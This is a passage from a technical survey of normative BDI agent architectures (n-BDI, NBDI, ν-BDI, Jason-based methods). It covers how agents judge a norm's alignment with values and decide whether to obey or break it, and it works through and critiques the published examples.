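| Below about 1.73 | First-to-announce |
| Between about 1.73 and 2.6 | Default |
| Above about 2.6 | First-in-time |

If Bob's owner has told him to look after achievement, as Alice's owner has told her to look after equality, Alice has strong reason to give achievement a high weight. If achievement is his only value, the announcement rule is the worst of the three for him. Alice would then propose the rule he is most likely to reject, while believing it is his favourite.

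The result also depends heavily on benevolence, which contributes 1.00 to Bob's total for the announcement rule and -1.00 to his total for the race rule. Without it, the race rule scores 0.27, the default rules -0.55 and the announcement rule -0.87. The example assumes that Bob means the same thing by benevolence as Alice. If he thinks a fair race is not unkind, the race rule could score highest.

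The score also depends on the unit of money. The arctangent is sensitive to small gaps, so earning 5 less than Alice scores -0.87, almost as low as the -0.96 for earning 16 less. Measuring earnings in units ten times as large would turn the gap of 5 into 0.5 and raise the score to -0.30, even though the catch and Bob's attitude would be the same.

Thresholds, like weights, can represent how important a value is. In their 2023 position paper, Montes and three co-authors suggest giving each value a threshold, so that an agent aims for a satisfactory level instead of the highest possible one. Suppose Bob insists on at least 0 for both achievement and benevolence. The announcement rule fails on achievement, while the race rule and the default rules fail on benevolence, the default rules only narrowly. Alice would then know to look for a different rule.

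One candidate is the original announcement rule, which chooses the announcer at random. On days when Bob announces, he earns 10 and Alice earns 5. His average score for achievement rises to 0 and benevolence stays at 1.00, so the rule meets both thresholds. His total rises from 0.13 to 1.50, and he would prefer the race rule only if he gave achievement more than about 13 times the weight of each other value. Alice's total falls from 3.84 to 3.09, still well above her totals for the other two rule sets.

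Real fishing communities also use chance to allocate good spots. Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-Level Natural Resource Management Institutions*, studies lotteries for fishing sites and describes them as procedurally fair. The alignment formula does not capture that kind of fairness. With a random announcer, both agents have expected earnings of 7.5. But the formula scores each outcome separately before averaging, and in every outcome one agent earns 10 and the other 5, so the equality score is the same as when Alice always gets the better spot. To reward equal chances, a designer would have to compute each agent's expected earnings first and then score those.

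### Correcting the default prediction

Montes's figures for the default rules are based on the faulty prediction that the boats often fight. In the corrected prediction, nobody fights, and Alice earns 10 and Bob earns 5, as they do when Alice announces spot 1.

| | Default, as published | Default, corrected | First-to-announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's sum | 1.09 | 2.84 | 3.84 |
| Bob's sum, as Alice estimates it | -0.57 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

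Bob should therefore be indifferent between the two, whatever weights he gives the values. This would matter in a negotiation, because Montes assumes that the default rules stay in force if the agents fail to agree. Bob appears to have a reason to accept Alice's proposal under the published figures, but to gain nothing from it under the corrected ones.

Alice's remaining preference comes entirely from conformity. The announcement rule scores 1.00 because she keeps her word, and the default rules score 0 because she announces nothing. By this measure, a rule that makes her announce something and then do it is an improvement, even if the announcement has no effect on where anyone fishes. She might accept that if she values promise-keeping for its own sake. Otherwise, she should leave conformity out of the comparison, and then she too would be indifferent.

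### Whose predictions does Alice use?

When Alice adopts Bob's viewpoint, she changes only the last part of the calculation.

| Part of the calculation | Whose version Alice uses when she judges as Bob |
|---|---|
| Description of the game and its rules | Her own |
| What each outcome is worth to each player | Her own |
| How players choose | Her own |
| Facts about each outcome | Bob's, as she estimates them |
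| Meaning of the value | Bob's, as she estimates it |

Montes states this restriction on utilities and the model of choice explicitly, and made it to keep the focus on values. Alice therefore assumes that Bob expects the same consequences from a rule as she does. But people often disagree about a rule because they expect different consequences. Suppose Bob wrongly thinks that his boat is the slower one and that he would win only 38% of races. He would then expect the race rule to score about -0.23 on achievement, so Alice's estimate of 0.19 would have the wrong sign, even though she understood perfectly what he meant by achievement.

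Montes describes how to relax the restriction. In steps 3 and 4, Alice would replace her own utility function and model of choice with the ones she attributes to Bob. The code would hardly change, but Alice would need much more information about him. These changes would still not account for Bob's mistake about the boats, because the odds of winning a race are part of the game description. Alice would also need a version of that description from Bob's viewpoint and would have to build a second tree from it.

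The predictions also leave out any influence of values on what the players do. They assume that Alice and Bob both pursue money, and values serve only to score the result afterwards. Montes lists the role of values in agents' decisions as future work.

This can change the results completely. Suppose Alice chooses where to fish by equality alone, using $1 - 2G$ without the shift, and Bob chooses by achievement as Alice understands it. Under the race rule, if both head for spot 1, the loser has to make a journey and they end with 10 and 3, which scores 0.46 for equality. If Alice sails straight to spot 2, they end with 10 and 5, which scores 0.67. Spot 2 is her better choice wherever Bob goes, so Bob does best at spot 1. Nobody races, so benevolence rises from -1 to +1 for both agents, and Bob's achievement rises from 0.19 to 0.87.

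Under the announcement rule, the same Alice would again end up at spot 2, whichever spot she announced. Bob's score for achievement would be 0.87 instead of -0.87. His strongest objection to the rule depends on the assumption that Alice will use it to get rich, which an agent devoted to equality would not do.

A programmer could include values in the predictions by building them into the function that assigns utilities. But that function is in a Python file, while Alice's clauses about Bob are in her Jason belief base, so the programmer would have to connect the two. Alice would also need to know how much weight Bob gives each value, since a player needs a single number to choose by. And she would have to adopt each player's viewpoint at every end point before solving the game. She now does this only after solving it, and only for the viewpoint that interests her.

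The larger difficulty is that Bob's choices depend on what he expects Alice to do. Solving for an equilibrium assumes both players know each other's utilities. If Bob thinks Alice wants money when she wants equality, he will prepare for a race that never happens. To predict this, Alice would need second-order Theory of Mind, with clauses about what Bob thinks she values, and a model of choice that allows players to be wrong about each other.

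The model of choice is also open to doubt for other reasons. According to Kaivanto, research on how communities manage natural resources has found that predictions based on Nash equilibrium are false for the social dilemmas these communities face. He instead explains fishing lotteries with correlated equilibrium, in which each player follows a shared signal, such as a draw, and nobody gains by deviating as long as the others follow it. In his model, a lottery is self-enforcing where the fishing sites have similar yields.

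A lottery at Alice and Bob's fishery would need enforcement that the default rules don't provide. If the draw assigned Alice to spot 2, she could go to spot 1 anyway, and Bob would leave because he would probably lose a fight. She would then earn 10 instead of 5.

The alignment function always uses subgame perfect equilibrium, although the game engine by Montes and colleagues accepts other models of choice. Using correlated equilibrium to predict the effect of a lottery would require changing the program.

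### What evidence is there that the estimates are right?

Montes's thesis works through the complete calculation only for the fishers game. The example shows that an agent can compute two different judgements of the same rules, and a reader can largely reproduce the figures by hand. It does not test whether Alice's estimate of Bob is accurate, because Montes chose both Alice's semantics functions and the ones Alice attributes to Bob, and the results include no judgement by Bob himself. Montes acknowledges that Alice's conclusion is only as good as her estimates of Bob's beliefs and of what he means by each value.

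A simple experiment would give Bob his own semantics functions, written by somebody else, and his own information about the fishery. Alice would estimate $\mathrm{Algn}^{A,B}$ from what she had seen of him, Bob would compute his judgement directly, and the difference would measure her error. Repeating this with different kinds of mistake would show which matter most, for example whether it is worse for Alice to misjudge what Bob means by achievement or how fast he thinks his boat is. Another test would compare an agent's estimates with people's ratings of proposed rules.

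In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) still treat systematic detection of misalignment between a group's norms and its members' values as a challenge for future research. They add that agreement between norms and values does not last, because members join and leave and their values change. Alice could rerun her calculation after each change, but the result would be no better until a person or a learning method updated her clauses about Bob.

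## How BDI agents adopt norms and plan to comply with them

Suppose the harbour has adopted the first-come rule. Alice may think that it serves equality, but that judgement alone does not affect where she casts her net. A norm among her beliefs does nothing until her program connects it to a goal or a plan, and this adds five tasks to the BDI cycle:

1. Recognise the norm, for instance from a message by the harbour master.
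2. Decide whether it applies now. The first-come rule matters to Alice only at a spot that another boat has already reached.
3. Decide whether to adopt it, which means accepting it as a reason for forming goals.
4. Turn it into a goal or a limit on plans.
5. Resolve conflicts with other norms and with existing goals.

Adoption and compliance do not always occur together. Alice complies without adopting the rule if she happens to prefer an empty spot, and she may adopt the rule but break it in a storm when the only sheltered spot is taken.

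Some early designs settle the third task in advance. An agent built with the NoA architecture always tries to obey norms, and one built with BOID ranks obligations and desires in an order the programmer fixes. In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2014) object that no fixed order suits circumstances the programmer did not foresee. In their alternative, n-BDI, the agent decides each time using its degrees of belief and desire.

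### A threshold for willingness

An n-BDI agent has two extra stores, one for the norms in force and one for those that apply at the moment. Each norm specifies an obligation or prohibition, what it concerns, the role it binds, when it starts and stops applying, and any sanction or reward. In the paper's example, firefighters must abort a rescue once it becomes risky. This duty lasts until the fire is out and carries no sanction or reward.

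One firefighter is inside a burning building and is 0.5 certain that the rescue is risky. The agent decides what to do as follows:

1. **Salience.** Three experts rate the norm's importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent trusts each expert less the further that expert's rating is from the others, which gives weights of 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675. The weighted average is 0.64, compared with a plain average of 0.58.
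2. **Relevance.** The agent multiplies salience by its certainty that the rescue is risky and its certainty that it is on duty as a firefighter: 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
3. **Willingness.** The agent compares the consequences of obeying, $F$, with those of violating, $V$. Each consequence $c$ has a probability $p_c$ and a desirability $d_c$ between -1 and 1:

$$W = \frac{\sum_{c \in F} p_c d_c}{\sum_{c \in F} p_c} - \frac{\sum_{c \in V} p_c d_c}{\sum_{c \in V} p_c}$$

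The firefighter has no preference about aborting in itself, and it values its own life and a victim's life at 1 each. Aborting gives it a 0.5 chance of survival, while continuing gives it a 0.25 chance of saving another victim. Its willingness to abort is therefore 0.5/1.5 - 0.25/1.25 = 0.13.

4. **Adoption.** This exceeds the example's threshold of 0.05, so the agent forms a desire to abort. The strength of the desire is relevance times willingness, 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04.

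The firefighter then drops its intention to continue and leaves. The example's only stated reason is that a plan for leaving exists, which does not explain how a desire of 0.04 displaces an intention of degree 1. Salience and risk affect only the strength of the desire, because the threshold applies to willingness alone.

Another problem is that the formula averages the consequences instead of adding them. Suppose the fire service offers a guaranteed reward for aborting, and the firefighter values that reward at 0.1. The first term becomes (0.1 + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.24, and willingness falls to 0.04, so the reward makes the agent disobey.

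Criado and colleagues tested the design on simulated grids in which a new fire breaks out at every step and the firefighter dies if fire cuts off the exit. They compared three n-BDI firefighters, which differ in how much they value their own life and the victims' lives, with one firefighter that ignores the norm and another that aborts whenever more than 31% of the neighbouring squares are burning. They chose the 31% limit and a willingness threshold of 0.08 because these gave the best results in trial runs. They measured victim survival relative to the average number of victims saved by the firefighter that ignores the norm.

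| Firefighter | Victims saved | Firefighter survives | Combined success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fixed limit on risk | 81.0% | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| n-BDI, values both equally | 87.8% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| n-BDI, puts itself first | 84.2% | 79.8% | 66.2% |
| n-BDI, puts victims first | 99.9% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

The best n-BDI firefighter scores about 6% higher, in relative terms, than the fixed-limit firefighter. But it also uses the distances to the door and to the victims, while the fixed-limit firefighter considers only the fire around it, so the gain may come from the extra information and not from reasoning about norms. The success measure also multiplies the firefighter's survival rate by the victims' survival rate, which gives one firefighter's life as much weight as the lives of all the victims together. Someone who counted every life equally could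 prefer the firefighter that puts victims first.

### Adoption by coherence

In an earlier version of n-BDI, the agent adopts the norms that best fit its existing beliefs. In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance* (2010), Criado, Argente and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are beliefs, norms and the instances of norms that seem to apply. Links have positive weights where one node supports another and negative weights where they conflict. The agent divides the nodes into accepted and rejected sets so that the total weight of the satisfied links is as large as possible, and only accepted norms affect its desires.

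Suppose one harbour rule, with degree 0.9, obliges Alice to land her catch at the north quay, and another, with degree 0.6, forbids it. The link between them has weight -0.6, the negative of the smaller degree, which favours accepting one rule and rejecting the other. Which rule Alice accepts depends on the rest of the graph, including her evidence that each rule is currently active.

Permissions serve as exceptions to prohibitions. The link between a prohibition and a permission for the same act has a weight of 1 minus the sum of their degrees. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of -0.7, which is a strong conflict, while degrees of 0.4 and 0.5 give +0.1, which is no conflict.

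Coherence also lets the agent drop a norm. The underlying logic has rules for adding a statement to a store but none for deleting one. As evidence grows that a norm has expired, the agent's belief that it is still in force weakens, and the norm's instance loses support in the graph.

An accepted obligation of degree $\rho$ then changes two desires, one for the required state and one against it:

$$\delta^{+}_{\text{new}} = \max(\rho, \delta^{+}), \qquad \delta^{-}_{\text{new}} = \min(\delta^{-}, 1 - \delta^{+}_{\text{new}})$$

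Suppose Alice wants to leave a spot to degree 0.2 and is averse to leaving to degree 0.6. An obligation of degree 0.7 to leave raises her desire to 0.7 and lowers her aversion to 0.3. This keeps her desires consistent, but it also halves her aversion, even though leaving is as bad for her as before.

The degree of an instance depends partly on the average of the agent's certainty that the norm has come into force, its certainty that the norm has not expired, and the degree of the norm itself. With values of 0.1, 1 and 1, the average is 0.7, so a norm that has probably not come into force looks quite active. The 2014 version avoids this error by multiplying the certainties instead. Criado and colleagues report no test of the coherence method.

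### Weighing obedience against violation

In *NBDI* (2011), Neto, da Silva and de Lucena describe an agent that works with priorities instead of probabilities. The agent first generates its desires without regard to norms, then gives each active norm one score for obeying and another for violating. The score for obeying rises if an obligation or a reward matches something the agent wants, and falls if a prohibition blocks something it wants. The score for violating depends on the punishment. The agent intends to obey if the score for obeying is at least as high as the score for violating.

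In the example, a rescue team wants to evacuate aid workers in bad weather, and each element of a norm counts for one point.

| Norm | Obey | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the aid workers | +3 | -1 |
| Do not evacuate in bad weather | -1 | -2 |
| Do not use helicopters in bad weather | +1 | -1 |

Obeying the first norm scores 3 because it matches the team's goal and brings two rewards, more troops and extra helicopters. The agent would obey each of the three norms if it considered them separately, but it cannot obey both of the first two, so it compares the two ways to resolve the conflict. Obeying the first and violating the second gives 3 - 2 = 1, while the reverse gives -1 - 1 = -2, so the team evacuates the workers. The third norm lowers the priority of any plan that uses helicopters, and the agent picks a plan without them.

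NBDI also checks for a conflict when the agent intends to violate both an obligation and a prohibition on the same state. This check is sensible because the agent will satisfy one of the two norms whatever it does.

The published algorithm does not produce these scores. The punishments in the example are obligations to hand back troops or helicopters, and in the algorithm a punishment of that form can only raise the score for violating a norm or leave it unchanged. All three violation scores would then be 0. The agent would decide at once to violate the second norm, and the team would still evacuate, so the outcome does not reveal the error. But if the harbour punished Alice by obliging her to pay a fine, the algorithm would never count the fine against breaking the rule.

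### Restrictions on plan steps

A norm often rules out only some ways of carrying out a plan. An earlier system by Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck responded to a prohibition by suppressing plans that would violate it, but its norms could target only either one very specific version of a plan or every version. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) presents ν-BDI, a design that allows more precise restrictions. Its norms can limit what fills the blanks in a plan's steps, such as which areas people may move to.

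In the example, area 1 floods. The agent's plan is to isolate the area, evacuate its people to another area, and send in emergency crews from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the crews to come from nearby, which here means area 2, 3 or 4. The agent has six ways to choose where the people go and where the crews come from.

| People go to | Crews come from | Safe destination | Nearby crews | Score |
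|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | No | No | -2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Yes | No | 0 |

The agent simulates each option on a copy of its beliefs before choosing. This is necessary because isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. A check at the start would find no ban on evacuating people to area 2, since the ban comes into force only after the first step. The score is

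$$U = U_{\text{base}} + f w_f - v w_v$$

where $U_{\text{base}}$ is the value of achieving the goal, $f$ and $v$ count the norms fulfilled and violated, and $w_f$ and $w_v$ are their weights. In the table the base value is 0 and both weights are 1. The fourth option wins, but if it were unavailable the agent could still choose one of the others. A designer who wants strict obedience can set the base value and $w_f$ to 0 and discard any plan as soon as its score turns negative.

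However, every violation has the same weight. Evacuating people to an unsafe area and bringing crews from slightly too far away both lead to a score of 0. The agent also assumes that all its actions succeed, so it would not foresee a violation caused by a blocked road.

### Norm-aware agents in existing languages

Most of these designs require a modified BDI interpreter. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) instead gives programmers a method for writing norms as ordinary plans, which existing languages such as Jason can run without changes to the interpreter. The paper compares earlier systems by whether an agent can add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, knowingly violate a norm, and consider norms when choosing between plans.

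| System | Adds steps | Knowingly violates | Chooses plans by norms | Runs on an unmodified BDI platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck | No | No | Partly | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

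N-2APL and N-Jason schedule goals and norms by deadline and priority. JaCaMo notifies an agent of new obligations but leaves the reasoning to the agent's programmer. Systems based on social commitments, which are promises between agents, usually have no sanctions to weigh. The table omits n-BDI, and its first "No" is debatable because Winikoff and colleagues themselves describe Meneguzzi and Luck's agent as adding goals to meet obligations.

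The method has four steps. In the example used to illustrate it, an agent has to get to work and could walk, share a ride, drive or take public transport. Public transport passengers must have a ticket or risk a fine.

1. The programmer turns the norm into a goal with three plans: violate it, comply with it, or carry on because it does not apply.
2. The programmer finds where the agent's existing plans could break the norm and adds a link there. If passengers can buy tickets only at the station, the link has to come at that point in the journey.
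3. The programmer labels each option with its relevant features, such as speed, cost and sustainability.
4. While running, the agent uses its preferences over these features to choose a plan. The cost of obeying or breaking the norm counts as part of the cost of public transport.

In Jason, the plans for the ticket norm look roughly like this:

```
+!ticket_norm : passenger & best(ticket_norm, ride_free) <- true.
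+!ticket_norm : passenger & best(ticket_norm, pay) <- !buy_ticket.
+!ticket_norm : not passenger <- true.
```

The condition `best` holds for a plan if the agent prefers no other available plan to it. In the example, the agent prefers faster options and uses cost to break ties. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so public transport ties with driving on speed. Sharing a ride costs 3, driving 2 and a ticket 1, and the agent estimates the expected cost of a fine at 1.5. It multiplies the ticket price by a factor that is below 1 if it likes to support public services.

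| Values sustainability | Other conditions | Factor | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Has a car | Any | Drives |
| No | Has no car | Any | Shares a ride |
| Yes | Has no car | 0.5 | Takes public transport and buys a ticket |
| Yes | Has no car | 2 | Takes public transport without a ticket |
| Yes | Has a car, and driving is cheaper than usual | 1 | Drives |

In the third row, the agent perceives the ticket's cost as 0.5, which is less than the expected fine, and in the fourth row it perceives the cost as 2. In the last row, an agent unaware of the norm would take public transport because it would see no cost in doing so. The programmer also lists loss of reputation as a consequence of travelling without a ticket, but reputation never affects the choice because the example's preferences compare only speed and cost.

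Winikoff and colleagues show that adding a norm requires only local changes to the agent. For a rule that holders of reduced-price tickets must carry proof, they add one goal with its plans, adjust the link and redefine who counts as an ordinary passenger. The agent can also reconsider complying after a failure. For example, if it sets out for the office to respect a limit on working from home, but the journey fails and makes it late for a meeting, it breaks the limit and joins from home.

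The method has trouble with prohibitions on states, such as "do not be on a train without a ticket", because agents written in BDI languages do not look ahead to see which actions lead to the forbidden state. The programmer can often forbid the action instead, such as boarding without a ticket. Future work includes adding norms while the agent is running and building a larger system to measure how much the extra reasoning slows the agent down.

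### Looking ahead before committing to a goal

An agent that notices a norm only when it reaches the relevant step may already have wasted a long journey. *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (Hübner, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Jason agent that checks the whole route before it commits to a goal. The agent has models of how its actions change the environment, which action it prefers in every state, and the norms. The norm model records which norms are active, because being in a closed area is a violation only while the closure lasts.

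The agent simulates itself following its first preference at each step. If it reaches the goal without violating a norm, it commits to the goal. Otherwise, it searches its existing plans for another sequence of choices that would do so. It picks the sequence that departs least from its preferences, or drops the goal if it finds none. It never invents a plan, because Hübner and colleagues treat the programmer's plans as a safety boundary.

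The researchers tested the agent on a grid where the shortest route crosses a limited traffic zone. In the first test, a norm bans agents from the zone after step 10. The agent finds a route that passes through part of the zone and leaves before the ban starts, which is shorter than going all the way around. In the second test, the ban applies only before step 10, and the agent waits six steps and then takes the shortest route. The researchers changed only the norm between the tests, not the agent's plans.

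Hübner and colleagues sort earlier designs by how far ahead they check an agent's behavior. BOID and NoA check the next action, while NBDI and ν-BDI check a plan. They found no other design that checks everything an agent will do to reach a goal. NBDI compares norms with goals, but it would detect no conflict between a ban on entering a zone and the goal of reaching a destination outside it, even if the only plan led through the zone.

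Simulating the first preferences takes time proportional to the length of the route, but the time needed to search for alternatives can grow exponentially. As published, the simulation stops only at the goal or at a violation, so an agent whose preferences led it in circles would simulate forever unless the programmer set a limit. The predictions depend on the agent knowing the environment perfectly and on nobody else changing it, conditions that would rarely hold at a fishery with two boats.

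The agent never chooses to break a norm. A lifeboat running this program would abandon a rescue if every route crossed a closed area. Hübner and colleagues plan to let the agent break norms deliberately and name n-BDI as a starting point.

### Whether the norm is a good one

Apart from the anticipatory agent, which always obeys, these designs mainly compare how obeying or violating a norm would affect the agent's own goals. None of them checks whether the norm serves a value. Salience in n-BDI comes closest to a judgement of the norm itself, but it records how important other people say the norm is. The traveller who discounts the ticket price acts on a value but never considers whether requiring tickets makes public transport better.

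Alice could use her own alignment score as the salience of a norm. In n-BDI this would change only the strength of the resulting desire, because the threshold applies to willingness. Willingness also concerns one agent's next decision, whereas alignment concerns what happens when a rule is in force for everybody.

In the earlier example of the warden who acts on a quarter of reports, Alice earns more on average by casting her net at Bob's spot than by leaving. If income is her only desire, she has no reason to adopt the first-come rule and will cast. Yet the outcome is better by her own measure of equality if she leaves. She could have supported the rule for the sake of equality and would still break it, because nothing in her decision connects her calculation of income with her calculation of equality.

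## Using values to decide whether to obey or break a norm

If Alice cares about equality, she can use that value to judge the first-come rule and to decide whether to obey it today. The two answers can differ because the rule's alignment with equality is an average, while her decision whether to comply concerns one act in circumstances she can already see.

*Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A park bans vehicles to keep visitors safe, but a visitor has a heart attack and an ambulance needs to get in. Suppose the ban scores 0.5 for safety on an ordinary day and -1 on a day with such an emergency, which happens once in a thousand days. Its alignment with safety is 0.999 × 0.5 - 0.001 × 1, or about 0.50. The ban is a good rule overall, but the ambulance driver should still break it in the emergency because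 obeying it would make the visitor less safe.

A poor rule can also be worth obeying. Suppose the harbour makes boats pass each other on the side where the current is stronger. Alice may be right that the opposite rule would be safer, but she would cause a collision if she ignored the existing one while everyone else followed it. Sileno and Zurek distinguish outward compliance with a group's norms from agreement between those norms and an agent's own values. Alice's obedience therefore doesn't mean she agrees with the rule, and the ambulance driver still agrees with the ban despite breaking it.

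### Values that can run low

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You* (2017), present a way for a Jason agent to choose its plans by several values at once. Each value $v$ has a target $T(v)$ and a current level $S(v)$, which falls over time unless something promotes the value. It also has a salience, $\mathrm{sal}(v,g)$, for how much it matters to the goal $g$. The agent looks for the plans that make this total as small as possible:

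$$\sum_{v} \mathrm{sal}(v,g)\,\big(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\big)^2$$

Here $S(v)$ includes the effects of the plans. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. A level above the target adds no benefit.

In the example, a care robot chooses a meal for an elderly person. It has to consider the whole sequence of choices, because the meal determines how the robot can get it. For instance, it can walk to the local pizzeria in good weather but has to drive in bad weather. An industrial solver took about a quarter of a second to find an answer. The table gives each meal's expected effects and resulting total when all targets are 100, all saliences are 1, and the current levels are 110 for desire (what the user feels like eating), 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability.

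| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local firm | +20 | -3 | -20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | -5 | -10 | -5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | -7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | -10 | -1 | +20 | 7,641 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the local pizza is best here, but their formula ranks the frozen meal higher. Desire is already above its target, so the pizza's main advantage adds nothing to its score. They also report that the multinational's pizza wins if wealth becomes more important and sustainability stops mattering. These changes cannot explain that result, because the frozen meal is both cheaper and healthier. Either the printed figures or the program must differ from the description.

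The robot has no norms to obey. Winikoff and colleagues later adopted the idea of labelling options with what matters about them and applied it to the ticket norm, but they left out the changing levels. Those levels would affect Alice's decision. Suppose her targets for income and equality are both 100, with equal salience. Casting her net at Bob's spot adds 8 to her income level and subtracts 5 from her equality level, while leaving adds 5 to each.

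| Levels beforehand | Total if she casts | Total if she leaves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, equality 95 | 1,124 | 1,225 | Breaks the rule |
| Income 90, equality 70 | 1,229 | 650 | Obeys |

It seems reasonable for Alice to be more willing to break the rule when she is short of money. But her high level of equality also contributes to the first decision, so a run of fair days makes her more willing to be unfair. Bob, who has to share the water with her, may not accept her earlier fairness as a justification.

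The model also assumes that conflicting values are never both important. This assumption follows Schwartz's circle, but it excludes some of the dilemmas where an agent would most need help.

### Adding values to willingness

An n-BDI agent already calculates its willingness to comply from the consequences of obeying and violating a norm. Criado et al. (2013) proposed functions for this that use both rational and emotional factors, so that agents could have different personalities. Jazon Szabo and colleagues then added an explicit store of values to a normative BDI architecture. Each entry records that a condition promotes or demotes a value, which can raise or lower the agent's willingness to comply. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms* (2020) explains that societies often protect their values through norms,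 so an agent should reason about the two together.

The warden example shows what such an addition can do. Alice earns 5 if she leaves Bob's spot and 6.5 on average if she casts. On a scale where 10 is worth 1, her willingness to obey is 0.50 - 0.65 = -0.15, so she does not adopt the rule. By her measure of equality, leaving scores 0.67 and casting 0.50. If she enters these scores as further consequences in n-BDI's formula, willingness becomes

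$$W = \frac{0.50 + 0.67}{2} - \frac{0.65 + 0.50}{2} \approx 0.01$$

Alice's willingness is positive but below the threshold of 0.05 from the firefighter example, so she does not adopt the rule. If she gave equality three times the weight of income, her willingness would rise to about 0.09 and she would adopt it, so her judgement of the outcome now affects what she does.

The result depends on the weights and the threshold, and someone has to choose both. A single figure for willingness also doesn't show which consideration decided the outcome, or whether a mistaken belief about the warden caused it.

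### Arguing about a violation

Bench-Capon and Modgil want an agent to be able to give its reasons. They use Atkinson and Bench-Capon's value-labelled transitions, and divide the reasoning into three stages:

1. **Formulate the problem.** The agent builds a labelled model of the situation.
2. **Settle the facts.** The agent decides what it believes about the current state and what the others will do.
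3. **Choose an option.** The agent builds arguments for and against each action, then uses its ordering of values to decide which arguments survive.

An *audience* is an ordering of values, so named because the same argument can persuade one audience and not another. An argument's attack on another succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. For example, an argument from safety defeats one from progress for an audience that puts safety first. As long as no cycle of attacks involves only one value, each audience has exactly one set of acceptable arguments, which is never empty.

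The main example is the British rule that drivers must keep to the left, which serves safety and progress (keeping traffic moving). One car comes up behind a stationary obstacle while another approaches in the opposite lane, and both can still stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. The relevant values are each driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

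| The driver behind the obstacle | The oncoming driver | Effect on values |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Does anything | Hits the obstacle, which demotes the driver's own progress and safety |
| Stops | Does anything | Demotes the driver's own progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows down | A head-on collision, which demotes both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | Demotes the oncoming driver's progress |
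| Changes lane | Changes lane | Demotes the oncoming driver's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | May demote pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Endangers pedestrians |

The first two rows obey the rule, and both demote at least one of the values it is meant to serve. That gives the driver a reason to consider breaking it. The main arguments would run as follows:

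- **For changing lane:** stopping would hold me up. This appeals to the driver's own progress.
- **Against changing lane:** we might collide head-on. This appeals to both drivers' safety.
- **Objection to the argument against:** the other driver can't be as reckless as I am, and will stop.
- **For mounting the pavement:** it gets me past the obstacle even if the other car keeps coming. This also appeals to progress.
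- **Against mounting the pavement:** I might hit somebody. This appeals to pedestrians' safety.
- **Objection to that:** there won't be any pedestrians at this time of night.

The two objections concern facts, so the driver has to settle them before comparing values. If a collision remains possible, the choice depends on how the driver orders the values. A driver who puts safety first accepts the argument against changing lane and stops, while one who puts progress first pulls out and hopes the other car will stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most people to obey the rule in this case.

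If no car is coming, the argument that changing lane risks a head-on collision has no support, and both kinds of driver should change lane. The ordering also determines how to break the rule. Changing lane and mounting the pavement both get the driver past the obstacle, but only mounting the pavement puts anyone at risk, so changing lane is better, however unlikely it is that somebody is walking there. A driver who stopped for an oncoming car can repeat the reasoning once it has passed, and then pull out.

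However, ranking values works poorly when risks are small. No driver can be certain that a road is empty, so if safety outranks progress whatever the odds, even a one-in-a-million chance of an unseen car would keep the driver behind the obstacle indefinitely. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention calculating expected values as an alternative. If a collision were 10,000 times as bad as having to wait, the driver should pull out when the chance of one is below 1 in 10,000. But this calculation needs numerical amounts as well as a ranking, and they leave the question of how much an action promotes a value to future work.

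### One norm seen from several perspectives

In the traffic example, the driver lists the consequences of each action and then compares values. *Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations* (Kammler, Mellema and Dignum, 2022) focuses more on how one rule changes the plans of different people, in order to simulate how a population responds to a new policy, such as a COVID-19 restriction. Its agents view a norm from a perspective, which consists of goals, available actions, the physical and social effects of those actions, and a fixed priority among values.

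An agent first checks whether its situation is familiar. If it is, the agent can follow a stored plan out of habit, without reconsidering its goals and values. If the situation has changed too much, the agent forms a new goal or plan. When a plan conflicts with a norm, the agent compares its own priorities with the values that the norm promotes and demotes. It may break a norm that demotes values it finds important. Otherwise, it looks for another action, then another plan, and gives up the goal if neither works. After a violation, the simulation activates the punishment and any duty to repair the damage.

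One example is a limit on the number of guests in a restaurant, set for safety. The owner values power and achievement most and needs to make money. The limit reduces income, so the owner first looks for savings and switches to cheaper meat in dishes such as goulash, where the sauce will hide the difference. The switch complies with the limit, but a model that treated the norm only as a cap on guests would miss it.

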